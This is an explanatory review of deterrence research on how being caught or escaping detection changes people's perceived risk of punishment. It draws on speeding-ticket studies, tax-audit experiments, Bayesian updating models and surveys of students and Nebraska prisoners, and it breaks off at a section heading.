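# How getting caught or escaping detection changes the perceived risk of punishment

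## What can a rule-breaker learn from being caught or getting away with it?

Deterrence is the prevention of rule-breaking by the threat of punishment. It depends on people's estimate of their chance of being caught and punished, which researchers call perceived sanction risk. This estimate may be far from the true chance. People form it partly from what they know of the law and partly from whether they were caught when they broke rules before. Studies by criminologists, economists and psychologists conflict on how these experiences change the estimate. Being caught raises perceived risk in some settings and lowers it in others.

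A driver who speeds to work every day can often go years before the police stop her and give her a first ticket. Elvik (2025), in *Risk of apprehension for road traffic law violations in Norway*, estimated the risk at 10 to 12 apprehensions per million kilometres of speeding, or one every 83,000 to 100,000 kilometres. At that rate, an average driver could speed on every trip for about eight to ten years before getting caught.

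A driver who gets a speeding ticket might decide that the risk of punishment is higher than she thought. The ticket is then a signal, an experience that carries information about the risk, and she updates, or revises her estimate. Drivers near Prague seem to have done this. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, found that a ticket cut the share of trips on which they broke the speed limit from 30% to 20%.

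Or she might learn nothing. If she already knew the odds, one ticket in nine years is about what she expected, and she has no reason to drive differently. Dušek and Traxler call this "zero updating". Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) point out that taxpayers in the basic economic model of tax evasion also know the audit rate and the penalties from the start, so they learn nothing from an audit and it doesn't change their next return.

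She might also feel safe for a while, thinking that after one ticket the next must be years away. If the police pick cars at random, she is wrong, because being stopped once doesn't change her chance of being stopped again. If the patrol has moved to another road, she may be right. *Tax compliance after an audit* (Kasper and Rablen, 2023) shows this fall in perceived risk among audited participants in an experiment where being audited did not depend on what people had reported. Tax researchers call it a bomb-crater effect, after the idea that no two shells land in the same hole.

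The ticket is the same in all three cases, but her reaction depends on her prior (her earlier estimate of the risk and her confidence in it) and on how she thinks the police choose whom to stop.

### Certainty, severity and swiftness

In *Deterrence*, Nagin defines three properties of punishment that recur throughout the literature. Certainty is the probability that someone who commits an offence receives a legal sanction. Severity is how onerous the sanction is. Swiftness, which criminologists also call celerity or immediacy, is the time between the offence and the punishment.

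Certainty is itself a product of several probabilities. In the simplest case

P(punished) = P(caught) × P(punished, if caught),

and a court case would add further terms for prosecution and conviction. The terms can be quite different in size. In the US government's survey of police contacts, Tapp and Davis (2024), in *Contacts Between Police and the Public, 2022*, report that 43% of drivers in traffic stops got a ticket and about 44% got a warning. A driver who escapes with a warning could reasonably raise her estimate of being stopped and lower her estimate of being fined, both on the strength of the same five minutes at the roadside.

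Tyler (2025) interprets the research as showing that the certainty of punishment affects conduct most, swiftness next and severity least. Nagin argues more narrowly that the certainty of being caught deters people more than anything that comes after it. The Czech speeding data support ranking severity low, since drivers fined about $85 slowed down no more, on average, than drivers fined about $40. The data give less support to ranking swiftness second, because Dušek and Traxler, in a later paper, detected no robust difference in speeding between drivers who got their tickets quickly and drivers who got them late.

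Mears and Stafford (2026), in *Deterrence*, note a problem with all such rankings. Every punishment has some degree of certainty, severity and delay, so a study that varies only one of them can measure its effect only at the levels the other two happened to have. In the Czech study, drivers above the speed at which the town sent out tickets were practically certain to get one, and both fines were modest. The result may not carry over to a place where detection is rare and the penalty ruinous.

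Each of these properties also has an actual value and a perceived one. Norwegian drivers overestimate the risk of apprehension, according to Elvik and Amundsen (2014), in *Trends in the risk of apprehension for traffic offences. An update*. It is less clear whether American drivers do. Zhang and Steinbach (2026), in *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, surveyed about 2,700 licensed drivers, and 62% thought the police were somewhat or very likely to catch a driver doing 15 mph over the limit on a freeway. Tapp and Davis estimate that the police stopped 5.2% of drivers for any reason in 2022. The 62% are not necessarily wrong, though, because the question could refer to one trip or a lifetime of them, and over a lifetime the police may well catch such a driver.

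*Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) more directly compared 1,500 people's estimates of the certainty, severity and swiftness of punishment in 54 urban counties with the actual figures for those counties. Even the rank orders did not match on any of the three measures. Apel's review, *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* (2022), concludes that people know the legal penalties imperfectly but do notice changes in enforcement, especially for offences that matter to them personally. Both findings leave room for people to learn from experience, since their estimates are not already accurate.

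### Specific and general deterrence

General deterrence is the effect of the threat of punishment on everyone who might offend. Specific deterrence is the effect of an actual punishment on the later conduct of the person who received it. Despite the name, the evidence does not always show that punishment reduces reoffending. Nagin's review found that imprisonment, compared with sanctions outside prison, has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it.

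Specific deterrence also covers more than learning about risk. Prison takes people off the street, puts them among other offenders and damages their chances of a job, and a criminal record often leads to a harsher sentence next time. Any of these can change what a person does later without changing their estimate of the risk of being caught. A speeding ticket can therefore provide better evidence about learning than a prison sentence. In the Czech town, the fine did not rise with earlier offences, nobody lost a licence over these tickets, and insurers never found out about them, so learning was the most plausible remaining reason why drivers slowed down after a ticket.

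### Two links: from enforcement to perception, from perception to conduct

Pogarsky, Piquero and Paternoster (2004), in *Modeling change in perceptions about sanction threats*, describe deterrence as a chain with two links. First, arrests, tickets and other information shape what people believe about the risk of punishment. Second, people who believe the risk is higher offend less. Decades of earlier research had dealt almost entirely with the second link and rarely examined where those beliefs come from.

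Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015) stress in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* that an arrest deters only if it raises the person's estimate of the risk of punishment and the higher estimate then reduces offending. The estimate can rise without changing behavior. Nagin describes a study by the economist Randi Hjalmarsson of young American men reaching the age at which they would be tried in adult court. Their estimate of the chance of going to jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

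The starting level of the estimate may explain some of these failures. Loughran and colleagues used interviews with 1,354 young people in Philadelphia and Phoenix, most of whom had committed felonies. A higher estimate of the risk of being caught went with less offending among those who put it between 30% and 90%, but not among those who put it below 30%. So an arrest that raises a boy's estimate from 10% to 20% may not change how much he offends.

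When enforcement fails to deter people, a study that records only whether they reoffend cannot show whether their perception of risk stayed the same or it changed without affecting their conduct. This discussion is mainly about how enforcement affects perception. It also covers conduct, partly because many of the best data sets record only that, so beliefs have to be inferred from it.

### Four kinds of experience

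A driver's own ticket is only a small part of her evidence about the risk of getting caught. She has also made thousands of trips without getting a ticket, and she sees and hears what happens to other people.

| | Punished | Not punished |
|---|---|---|
| **Own experience** | The police stop her and write a ticket | She speeds to work for years and nobody stops her |
| **Other people's experience** | A colleague complains about a fine | Faster cars overtake her every morning and get away with it |

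Punishment avoidance means committing an offence without being punished for it, and vicarious experience means learning from what happens to others. In 1993, the sociologists Mark Stafford and Mark Warr combined personal and vicarious experience of both punishment and punishment avoidance in a single theory. *Testing Deterrence Theory with Offenders* (2012) tested the theory among inmates of a work release facility.

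Unpunished offences are much more common than punished ones, at least on the road. In Zhang and Steinbach's survey, 91% of drivers said that others in their neighbourhood drove too fast on freeways at least sometimes. But it is easy to overlook that an offence has gone unpunished, because nobody is notified. It can also be unclear whether a driver has escaped punishment. Dušek and Traxler note that when a speed camera is involved, a week without a ticket may only mean that it hasn't arrived yet.

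Everyone has a history in all four cells, and Mears and Stafford conclude from this that the division between specific and general deterrence has no clear meaning. That seems too strong, because it is still useful to know whether a study looked at the people who were punished or at everyone else. But they are right that the effect of one ticket depends on everything the driver had seen before it, and two drivers with the same ticket may have very different histories.

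### Belief, conduct and detected conduct

Studies of being caught measure three outcomes: what people say the risk is, how often they break the rule, and how often they get caught. These are separate outcomes, and one can change without the others changing in the same way.

In the American survey, almost the same share of drivers thought the police were likely to catch a speeder (62%) as a drunk driver (63%). Yet 48% had driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway in the past month, and only 7% had driven when they thought they might be over the alcohol limit. The perceived risk of being caught cannot explain that gap. The perceived danger of the driving itself might, since 93% considered drink-driving very or extremely dangerous, against 48% for speeding. A change in someone's conduct is therefore weak evidence that their estimate of the risk of being caught has changed, unless the study can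 rule out other reasons.

It is harder to separate offending from detected offending, because most studies of reoffending measure only new arrests or convictions. The Czech study is an exception because its cameras recorded the speed of every passing car, 26 million trips in all. The police sent tickets only to cars at least 14 km/h over the limit and kept this threshold secret. Dušek and Traxler could therefore compare cars whose top speed was just below the threshold with cars just above it, which differed in little except the ticket. The ticket reduced speeding by a third and further tickets by 70%. A researcher with only the ticket records would have found the 70% drop and might have mistaken it for the fall in speeding.

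The gap arises because drivers get tickets only for extreme speeding. Cars that never got a ticket broke the limit on about 13% of their trips, and cars that did get one on about 19%, but only 0.3% of all trips were fast enough to qualify for a ticket. If drivers had worked out the secret threshold, they could have driven 13 km/h over the limit every day and never received another fine. Detected violations would have dropped to zero, though drivers would have obeyed the limit hardly any more than before. In fact, most of the speeding trips that disappeared turned into trips just under the legal limit, but this shift is visible only in the full camera record.

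The general relation is simple:

detected violations = actual violations × chance of detection.

Suppose people commit 1,000 violations and the authorities detect 5% of them, or 50. If the detection rate drops to 3%, perhaps because policing has changed, they detect only 30. This looks like a 40% improvement, even though people still commit 1,000 violations.

The chance of detection can drop because offenders take more care or because the authorities look less hard. According to Tapp and Davis, police stopped 8.1% of American drivers in 2018 and 5.2% in 2022. Zhang and Steinbach (2025) classed between 23% and 27% of drivers as speeders throughout the period they examined in *2024 Traffic Safety Culture Index*. The two measures are not closely matched, since police stop cars for many reasons and the survey relies on drivers' own reports, but they give no sign that speeding fell as stops did.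 Enforcement may also respond to violations. *Speed enforcement in Norway* (2015) models the amounts of speeding and policing as the joint result of a game between drivers and police. In such a model, neither amount can be used as a fixed standard for judging the other.

An inspection may miss much of an offence. In a laboratory experiment by Kasper and Alm with 333 participants, an audit could uncover only part of the income that a taxpayer had failed to declare. Someone who hid 1,000 euros and was caught for only 400 also learns that an audit can miss the other 600.

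### Why the settings give different answers

The evidence comes from repeated interviews with offenders and students, laboratory tax games, the records of tax offices and inspectors, traffic enforcement, and experiments in which people learn odds by trial and error. These sources disagree partly because they differ in how much people can learn from being caught or getting away with it. When an experimenter announces the audit probability, an audit gives participants no new information about it, and those who change their estimate anyway are making an error about chance. A real taxpayer does not know the audit rate, so revising her estimate may be sensible.

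It also matters whether the risk depends on what a person does. Kasper and Rablen compare a rule that selects people for audit regardless of their conduct with one under which taxpayers can learn to reduce their own audit risk. Field studies typically find better compliance after an audit, while laboratory studies frequently find worse. Kasper and Rablen attribute part of this conflict to such opportunities to learn.

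Repetition also affects how much evidence a person has about the risk of being caught. A commuter who speeds both ways collects several hundred signals a year, nearly all of them uneventful trips, so a single ticket is one signal among hundreds. Someone who files one tax return a year may have only a handful of earlier returns to weigh against her first audit.

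## How should a rational learner revise the estimate?

Bayesian updating, which revises beliefs by the rules of probability, gives a benchmark for these reactions. A person starts with several possible values for the risk and gives each a weight. After each experience, she shifts weight towards the values that made it more likely.

A driver thinks her town has either light patrols, with a 10% chance of a ticket each time she speeds, or heavy patrols, with a 30% chance. She considers the two equally likely, so her estimate is 20%. Then she gets a ticket. If 200 drivers like her, 100 in each kind of town, each sped once, the police would ticket 10 in the light-patrol towns and 30 in the heavy-patrol towns. Three out of four ticketed drivers would therefore face heavy patrols, so she should raise her estimate to 25%. If she had got away with it, she should have lowered her estimate to just under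 19%, by the same count.

### The updating rule

The economist Lochner (2001), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Study of Individual Perceptions*, derived a rule that works for any set of possible values. Let E be the mean of a person's belief about the risk, which is her estimate. Let V be the variance of the belief, a measure of how widely the values she considers possible spread around that mean. Then

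new estimate after an arrest = E + V/E

new estimate after an escape = E − V/(1 − E).

The driver's two possible values each lie 0.10 from the mean, so V is 0.10², or 0.01. A ticket adds 0.01/0.20 = 0.05 to her estimate, raising it from 20% to 25% as before.

V appears in both formulas because a person who is unsure of her estimate learns more from either outcome. E is the chance she gave to being arrested, so dividing by E makes an arrest change her estimate more when she expected it less. The formula for an escape divides by 1 − E, the chance she gave to escaping, so an escape changes her estimate more if she thought she would probably get caught.

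After an arrest, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each possible risk π by π itself and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The new mean is the average of π² divided by the average of π. Since the average of π² equals V + E², the new mean is (V + E²)/E, or E + V/E. An escape multiplies the weights by 1 − π instead, and the same steps give the second formula.

Before she offends, she expects a rise of V/E with probability E and a fall of V/(1 − E) with probability 1 − E. The expected rise is V and the expected fall is also V, so they cancel. This makes sense, because if she expected to raise her estimate tomorrow she should already have raised it today. If the true risk is p, and she has it wrong, the average movement is

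V(p − E) / [E(1 − E)],

which is positive if she underestimates the risk and negative if she overestimates it. A group of offenders who lower their estimates on average may therefore be learning correctly from a starting point that was too high.

Under either formula, an arrest cannot lower the estimate. People who think they are safer after being caught are either making a mistake or responding to something this simple model leaves out, such as a patrol that has moved elsewhere.

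### Why veterans should react less

Economists often describe beliefs about a probability with a beta distribution, because its two parameters work like a record of past cases. A person with a Beta(1,4) prior has the same beliefs as someone whose only information is a count of one arrest and four escapes, so she estimates the chance of arrest at 1/5. Each new arrest adds one to the first parameter, and each escape adds one to the second.

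| Prior | Equivalent record | Estimate | After an arrest | After an escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,4) | 1 arrest in 5 offences | 0.200 | 2/6 = 0.333 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| Beta(10,40) | 10 arrests in 50 offences | 0.200 | 11/51 = 0.216 | 10/51 = 0.196 |

The variance is 0.0267 for Beta(1,4) and 0.0031 for Beta(10,40), and putting these into Lochner's rule gives the same results. The two rows could also describe the same person at different times. If someone with a Beta(1,4) prior commits 45 more offences and the police catch her for nine of them, she ends up at Beta(10,40). An arrest before those offences would add 13 percentage points to her estimate, but an arrest after them would add less than two.

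Young offenders should therefore revise their estimates more than experienced ones. Lochner adds that people should quickly learn the risk of crimes they commit often, after which they learn little from another arrest for such a crime. Maniloff (2019), in *Can Learning Explain Deterrence?*, found that regulatory action deterred inexperienced oil and gas producers in Pennsylvania substantially more than experienced ones. This fits the rule, although new firms may differ in other ways, such as how many cheap improvements they have left to make.

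A more surprising outcome should also change the estimate more. Suppose V is 0.02. For someone who puts the risk at 0.10, an arrest adds 0.20 and an escape subtracts only about 0.02. For someone who puts it at 0.80, an arrest adds 0.025 and an escape subtracts 0.10. In general, an arrest moves an estimate E (1 − E)/E times as far as an escape does. A driver who thinks the chance of a ticket is 1 in 5,000 per trip should react 4,999 times as strongly to a ticket as to an uneventful trip. She will hardly notice the effect of one such trip, but over several years the trips add up to as much evidence as the ticket.

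### When an arrest should teach nothing

If a person already knows the risk, as in a laboratory game where she believes the announced audit rate, V is zero and both adjustments disappear, so no number of arrests or escapes should change her estimate.

The risk must also stay constant. If a tax office rechecks everyone it has caught cheating, a taxpayer who knows this should expect a higher risk after she is first caught, even though the audit taught her nothing about the office's rules. And if enforcement changes from year to year in ways offenders can't see, their old experience becomes outdated. Their uncertainty never shrinks to zero, so even an experienced offender should keep reacting to arrests and give recent ones more weight.

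An arrest may also affect someone who has nothing to learn from it, because it makes punishment easier to call to mind, an effect psychologists call salience. In *The Role of Experience in Deterring Crime*, Miceli, Segerson and Earnhart (2022) suggest a way to distinguish salience from Bayesian learning. Under Bayesian learning, the effect of one more arrest should shrink as a person gains experience. If the effect comes from salience, it need not shrink, and the time since the last punishment should matter more.

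### Adding the decision to offend

So far we have assumed that the person keeps offending whatever she learns. In Lochner's model, however, she commits a crime only if its benefit exceeds the punishment multiplied by her estimate of the risk. If the benefit is a quarter as large as the punishment, she offends while her estimate is below 0.25 and stops once it reaches that level.

Suppose 1,000 people have this threshold and a Beta(1,4) prior, and the true risk is 0.20. Their estimates start out correct, and all of them offend.

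| Offence | People who commit it | Caught | Their new estimate | Not caught | Their new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 200 | 0.333 | 800 | 0.167 |
| Second | 800 | 160 | 0.286 | 640 | 0.143 |
| Third | 640 | 128 | 0.250 | 512 | 0.125 |
| Fourth | 512 | 102 | 0.222 | 410 | 0.111 |

A person caught on any of the first three offences raises her estimate to 0.25 or more and stops. The 512 out of 1,000 people who escape all three times (0.8³ = 0.512) lower their estimate to 0.125. If the police catch one of them on the fourth offence, her estimate rises to only 0.222, and she carries on. To stop, she would need to be caught a second time by her seventh offence or a third time by her eleventh.

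Lochner extends the point about the cushion to people whose thresholds differ. Anyone still offending must have a threshold above the highest estimate she has ever held, so an arrest that only raises her estimate back to a level at which she has already offended will not stop her.

These people would all go on offending if they knew the true risk, since 0.20 is below 0.25. But if they follow the rule indefinitely, three quarters of them will eventually mistakenly stop after a run of bad luck, even though they reasoned correctly at every step.

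### Why active offenders are optimistic

After the third offence, the 512 people still offending put the risk at 0.125, well below the true 0.20. The 488 who have stopped put it at 0.296 on average. Everyone started with the same correct estimate and revised it correctly, so the difference comes entirely from selection, because the people who were caught stopped offending.

People who continue to offend keep getting evidence, and if they never stop, their estimates converge on the true risk. Those who have stopped get no more evidence of their own, so nothing corrects their overestimate of the risk. Psychologists call this the hot-stove effect. The same is true of people who never offended because their first estimate was too high. Lochner calls law-abiding behaviour an "absorbing state", meaning that nobody in the model ever leaves it.

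Lochner simulated this process with people whose true risks were 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and whose initial estimates were right on average. In every period after the first, active offenders underestimated their own risk and the others overestimated theirs. The overall average drifted slightly above the truth. The same thing happens in the example, where the average estimate of all 1,000 people is 0.208 after three offences. By then active offenders underestimate the risk, so further experience tends to raise their estimates, while nothing lowers the estimates of those who have stopped.

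A survey that finds low perceived risk among active offenders therefore cannot show by itself that optimism made them offend, or that they are deluded. A researcher also needs to know what the offenders believed before they started offending and what happened to them afterwards.

Lochner's model also offers a reason why crime falls with age. Arrests push a few people at a time past the level of perceived risk at which they give up crime, and they never resume it. When he gave everyone the same vague prior, centred on 0.5, participation in crime fell over ten periods by nearly a third among people whose true risk of arrest was 0.7, but by less than a tenth among those whose true risk was 0.3.

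This decline depends on Lochner's assumption that each person's benefit from crime is constant. Anyone who offended once and escaped is then sure to offend again, so a downward revision can't add to her offending, and only upward revisions change the total. Miceli and colleagues let the benefit vary from one opportunity to the next, which changes the result. Suppose the benefit is equally likely to be any amount from zero to the full loss she would suffer if punished. A person who estimates the risk of arrest at 0.20 then takes 80% of her opportunities to offend. After an arrest her estimate is 0.333 and she takes 67%, and after an escape it is 0.167 and she takes 83%. Since one offence in five ends in arrest, the average is still 80%.

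In this example, the offending rate is 17 percentage points lower among punished offenders than among unpunished ones, but learning does not change the overall crime rate. Experience causes this gap, but the gap overstates how much crime punishment prevents, because part of it comes from people who escaped and became bolder. The two effects cancel exactly only because of the distribution of benefits assumed here. With other distributions, learning can raise or lower crime overall.

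### Delayed effects of enforcement and lasting effects of luck

*Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System* (Lochner, 2003) shows that if people learn the risk only from their own arrests and escapes, a change in enforcement takes time to affect crime and continues to affect it after the change is reversed. When people already know the risk, the effect starts immediately and stops as soon as the change is reversed.

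Suppose that the police raise the risk for the same 1,000 people from 0.20 to 0.30, without anyone hearing about it.

| Number who commit each offence | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk stays at 0.20 | 1,000 | 800 | 640 | 512 |
| Risk is 0.30 for the first offence, then 0.20 | 1,000 | 700 | 560 | 448 |
| Risk is 0.30 throughout | 1,000 | 700 | 490 | 343 |

If they had known about the change, none of them would have offended, because a risk of 0.30 is above their threshold. Because they don't know, all 1,000 commit the first offence. The effect appears only at the second offence, once more of them have been arrested, and it grows from there. A one-period crackdown also has a lasting effect, because the extra 100 people it catches never offend again.

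Lochner's own simulation has more varied people and smaller changes. A permanent 5% increase in the true risk reduced participation by nearly 1% after ten periods among people with low or medium risk, and by about half as much among those with high risk. Much of the early reduction also appeared when the increase lasted only one period.

In this model, if the police become less active, people who have already stopped offending don't return to crime, because they don't find out about the change. The cut in enforcement affects crime only gradually, as current offenders and newcomers get arrested less often than their predecessors did. Someone who evaluated the cut soon afterwards could wrongly conclude that the policing had achieved nothing.

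In practice, the length of the delay depends on what people learn without being arrested. Lochner accepts that an announcement could have some immediate effect, though the long-run effect would still be larger. Apel's review found that people notice changes in enforcement, so the delay is probably shorter than in the example.

Luck has lasting effects for the same reason a short crackdown does. Two people may start with the same threshold and the same prior, but the police catch one on her first offence and the other on her fourth. Each has been arrested once, yet the first stops for good and the second carries on. A researcher who compares their number of arrests will find no difference, and may attribute the difference in their later lives to character. Lochner extends the argument to families, where a boy whose older brother gets away with crime becomes more likely to try it himself.

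The model also leaves out deliberate experimentation. A person who is very unsure of the risk might commit an offence partly to learn what it is, especially if she expects many more opportunities. Lochner notes that including this would give uncertain people another reason to offend, so the model would predict more crime early on.

### Other people's arrests and unequal skill

*Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime* (Sah, 1991) presents an earlier model in which people learn from their acquaintances' experiences as well as their own. Past crime then affects present beliefs, because what people see depends on how many of their acquaintances offended and how many of those were punished. Two groups that face similar conditions today can have different crime rates because their histories differ.

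Other people's escapes are harder to observe than their arrests. Suppose a taxpayer with a Beta(1,4) prior believes that half of her neighbours cheat. Out of 100 neighbours, she expects 50 to cheat and the tax office to punish 10 of them. That leaves 90 unpunished, of whom 40 cheated and 50 were honest. If she learns only that a certain neighbour wasn't punished, she should lower her estimate from 0.200 to 0.185. If she also learns that he cheated, she should lower it to 0.167. Miceli and colleagues conclude that authorities may deter more crime by publicising punishments and keeping quiet about unsolved cases.

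All this assumes that everyone faces the same risk. If some people are much better than others at avoiding detection, a neighbour's arrest may show only that the neighbour was careless. Lochner argues that a person's own record should then matter most, since it reflects both how hard the police look and how well she hides.

When offenders differ in skill, some of the optimism among those still active is also accurate. Suppose half of the 1,000 people in the example have a true risk of 0.10 and half have a true risk of 0.30, but all start with the same Beta(1,4) prior. After three offences, 536 are still active, and each estimates the risk at 0.125. More than two thirds of them are the skilled offenders, whose risk is 0.10, so the group's average true risk is 0.164. On average they still underestimate their risk, but by about half as much as when everyone's risk was 0.20.

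Official arrest rates are a poor standard for judging the accuracy of beliefs in these conditions. Suppose the skilled half of a population faces a 10% risk of arrest and the other half faces 40%. Everyone knows their own risk and offends only if it is below 25%. Only the skilled half offends, so 10% of crimes lead to an arrest. A survey of the whole population would find an average estimate of 25%, and people would seem to greatly exaggerate the risk even though every estimate is correct. Lochner offers this kind of selection as one reason why the young men in his survey data put the chance of arrest so far above the actual rate, though even the car thieves among them gave high estimates.

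## Do people think the risk is lower after offending without being caught?

On average they do, but criminologists at first usually took the evidence to show that fear of arrest keeps people from offending. In the 1970s they tested deterrence by asking people how likely an arrest would be if they committed a certain offence, and how often they had committed it in the past year. People who had offended more gave lower estimates. By 1982 there were more than 25 published reports of this kind.

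The flaw is that the survey records people's estimates of the risk after they have offended. Suppose 100 students all put the risk of arrest for shoplifting at 50%. Forty of them shoplift because their friends do, don't get caught, and lower their estimate to 30%. A survey taken afterwards would find an estimate of 30% among those who stole and 50% among the rest. This would look like deterrence, even though fear of arrest had no influence on who stole.

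The old reading works only if people's estimates of the risk stay the same from year to year, so that their current answer matches the one they would have given before they offended. *Estimating Perceptual Stability and Deterrent Effects* (Paternoster, Saltzman and colleagues, 1983) credits David Greenberg with making this objection in 1981. He was criticizing a survey that had correlated adults' current perception of legal punishment with offences they had committed at any time in their lives.

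### Two interviews, a year apart

*Deterrent and Experiential Effects* (Saltzman, Paternoster and colleagues, 1982) reported the first study that could separate the two explanations. Interviewers questioned 300 first-year students at a large American state university in the first half of 1975 and again about a year later. The paper covers petty theft, marijuana use and writing bad cheques. Students rated their own chance of arrest on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They also estimated how many of the next 100 people in town to commit the offence would be arrested.

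Interviewing students twice, a year apart, gives two correlations. The deterrent effect is the correlation between students' estimates of the risk at the first interview and their offending over the following year. The experiential effect is the correlation between their offending that year and their estimates at the second interview. If people who offend come to think the risk is lower, the second correlation should be negative.

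The deterrent and experiential effects were both negative. For the arrest of other people, the deterrent effect was weak and always smaller than the experiential one. Both effects were modest but consistent for the student's own arrest. Saltzman and colleagues concluded that earlier research had made deterrence look much stronger than it was by counting the experiential effect as part of it.

The same team analysed these interviews several times. Paternoster, Saltzman and colleagues (1982), in *Causal Ordering in Deterrence Research*, again found more evidence that offending lowers perceived risk than that perceived risk deters offending, and wanted a third round of interviews to check this. Paternoster, Saltzman and colleagues (1983), in *Perceived Risk and Social Control*, combined five offences into one index, adding vandalism and thefts of $10 to $100. Perceived risk had a correlation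 of −0.33 with past offending, which a researcher with only one round of interviews would have reported as deterrence, and −0.18 with later offending.

The deterrent effect disappeared (the coefficient was +0.06) once the analysis controlled for sex, earlier offending, grades, moral beliefs, ties to family and friends, and the disapproval students expected from them. The experiential effect shrank to −0.14 but remained statistically significant.

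*Estimating Perceptual Stability* added 262 pupils at one high school, who filled in questionnaires six months apart. The pupils' estimates of the risk of getting caught fell for every offence except under-age drinking. The college students' estimates of their own risk of arrest fell for every offence except vandalism. Since most offenders in both groups had presumably not been caught, Paternoster and colleagues took these falls as signs of learning.

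Some of the falls in perceived risk are hard to explain by people escaping detection. Only nine of the college students (3%) committed a theft of $10 to $100 between the interviews, yet the group's average estimate of the risk for that offence fell significantly. The other students may have heard from friends how rarely the police catch anyone, or may have given a more considered answer the second time.

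The gap between the experiential correlation (−0.33) and the deterrent correlation (−0.18) is probably exaggerated, because each experiential correlation used two answers from the same interview, while each deterrent correlation used answers given months apart. A student who has just admitted to shoplifting may play down the risk a few minutes later to make her conduct seem sensible. This would strengthen the experiential correlation but not the deterrent one.

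### The shell of illusion

Saltzman and colleagues had suggested that people learn most from their first few offences. The college data seemed consistent with this. Risk estimates were least stable for bad cheques and marijuana. Of those who wrote a bad cheque during the year, 61% were doing so for the first time, compared with 18% for marijuana use and 5% for petty theft.

Minor and Harry (1982), in *Deterrent and Experiential Effects in Perceptual Deterrence Research*, repeated the study with an interval of only three months. They too found that estimates were unstable and that experiential effects were larger than deterrent ones. But in both their own data and Saltzman's, the people whose estimates changed were mainly those who had begun with high ones. Whether the offence was new to them mattered less, so they called this a naïveté effect rather than a novelty effect.

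Lochner's updating rule predicts the same pattern, because an escape is more surprising to someone who expected to be caught. Another possible explanation is that people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one later, even if nothing has happened in between. That should lower the high estimates of offenders and non-offenders alike, so it doesn't easily explain why the fall went with offending. But it can't be ruled out entirely, because a student who says she is "very likely" to be caught and then shoplifts may never have believed her own answer.

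In 1980 the sociologist Charles Tittle used the term "shell of illusion" for the idea that people who have never tried an offence overestimate the risk of arrest until they test it. Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga suggest in *Deterring Delinquents* (2006) that television contributes to this illusion, since the criminals on it usually get caught. Tittle's idea reverses an older view that delinquents are the ones who misjudge the risk. In 1967 Donald Claster had found that delinquents gave lower estimates of their risk of arrest than other boys, and concluded that the delinquents had a deluded belief in their own "magical immunity".

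The difference in estimates doesn't show which group is closer to the truth, so it can't establish either view on its own. Both views could be partly right, since selection can leave active offenders too optimistic even when everyone learns correctly. To test whether offenders learn from what happens to them, a researcher needs to know how often each one got caught.

### Convicted men in Nebraska

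Julie Horney and Ineke Haen Marshall collected that information from men entering Nebraska's prisons, usually within a week of their arrival. Their published article, *Risk Perceptions Among Serious Offenders* (1992), used interviews with 1,046 of the men. Their fuller report, *Perceived Risk of Arrest and Behavioral Experience*, covers 1,061.

Each man looked at a calendar of the three years before the arrest that had put him in prison. The interviewer crossed out any months the man had spent locked up, then asked how many times he had committed each of nine crimes in the remaining months and how many of those offences had led to an arrest. The man also estimated his chance of being arrested, from 0% to 100%, if he committed each crime.

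Among convicted felons in Nebraska, men who had committed a particular crime rated its risk of punishment lower than men who had not. This was true for all nine crimes, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.23. In a student survey, people who have never committed burglary are mostly law-abiding, but in the Nebraska sample they had committed other crimes. A car thief could therefore still overestimate the risk of punishment for burglary, which suggests that people learn the risk of each crime separately.

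Horney and Marshall then compared three measures of the men's experience of arrest. Men with more lifetime arrests gave slightly lower estimates of risk for every crime, probably because they had also committed many offences. The number of arrests for the particular crime correlated positively with perceived risk for some crimes and negatively for others. The ratio of arrests to offences correlated positively with perceived risk for all nine crimes, from 0.10 for assault to 0.44 for robbing businesses, and seven of the nine correlations were statistically significant. In the published article, they controlled for age, race, education, drug use and age at first arrest, and also concluded that the men based their estimates on this ratio.

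The ratio of arrests to offences is a better test than a count of either alone, which leaves out half of the evidence. Horney and Marshall compare a man who has written hundreds of bad cheques and been arrested twice with a man who has written one and been arrested for it. The first has more arrests but much better reason to feel safe. If both began with the Beta(1,4) prior from the previous section and the first man wrote 200 cheques, he should now put his risk at 3/205, or about 1.5%, and the second man should put his at 2/6, or 33%. A count of offences alone doesn't distinguish 200 unpunished cheques from 200 punished ones.

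The ratio still doesn't reflect how much evidence a person has. It is zero whether a man got away with one burglary or 200, although 200 are much stronger evidence that burglary is safe. Under the same prior, his estimate of the risk should be 17% after one and 0.5% after 200.

The men's average estimates, in percent, show how arrests and escapes went together with perceived risk:

| Crime | Committed it, no arrest | Arrested for under half of offences | Arrested for over half | Did not commit it |
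|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 35 | 34 | 51 | 55 |
| Robbery of a business | 26 | 51 | 64 | 70 |
| Robbery of a person | 36 | 64 | 54 | 57 |
| Assault | 64 | 59 | 69 | 71 |
| Theft | 30 | 35 | 51 | 49 |
| Car theft | 30 | 40 | 49 | 59 |
| Forgery and bad cheques | 54 | 59 | 72 | 67 |
| Fraud | 57 | 58 | 73 | 71 |
| Drug dealing | 41 | 54 | 78 | 62 |

For seven of the nine crimes, the men who had escaped arrest gave the lowest estimates. For every crime except robbery of a person, men arrested for under half of their offences gave lower estimates than men who had not committed the crime. Men arrested for more than half came closer to the latter group's estimates or exceeded them. The shell of illusion predicts this pattern if novices begin with estimates that only a very unlucky offender's record would justify.

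Oddly, though, burglars with no arrests for burglary in three years still put the risk at 35%. They may have started with a much higher estimate and revised it slowly. They also gave their answers in prison, shortly after the police had caught them for something.

Horney and Marshall acknowledge that they could not establish the order of events either, because they interviewed each man only once. A man who thinks burglary is safe may carry on after an arrest and add unpunished burglaries to his record, which lowers his ratio. His low estimate would then be a cause of the low ratio as well as a result of it.

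### Minor offences, long gaps and missing arrests

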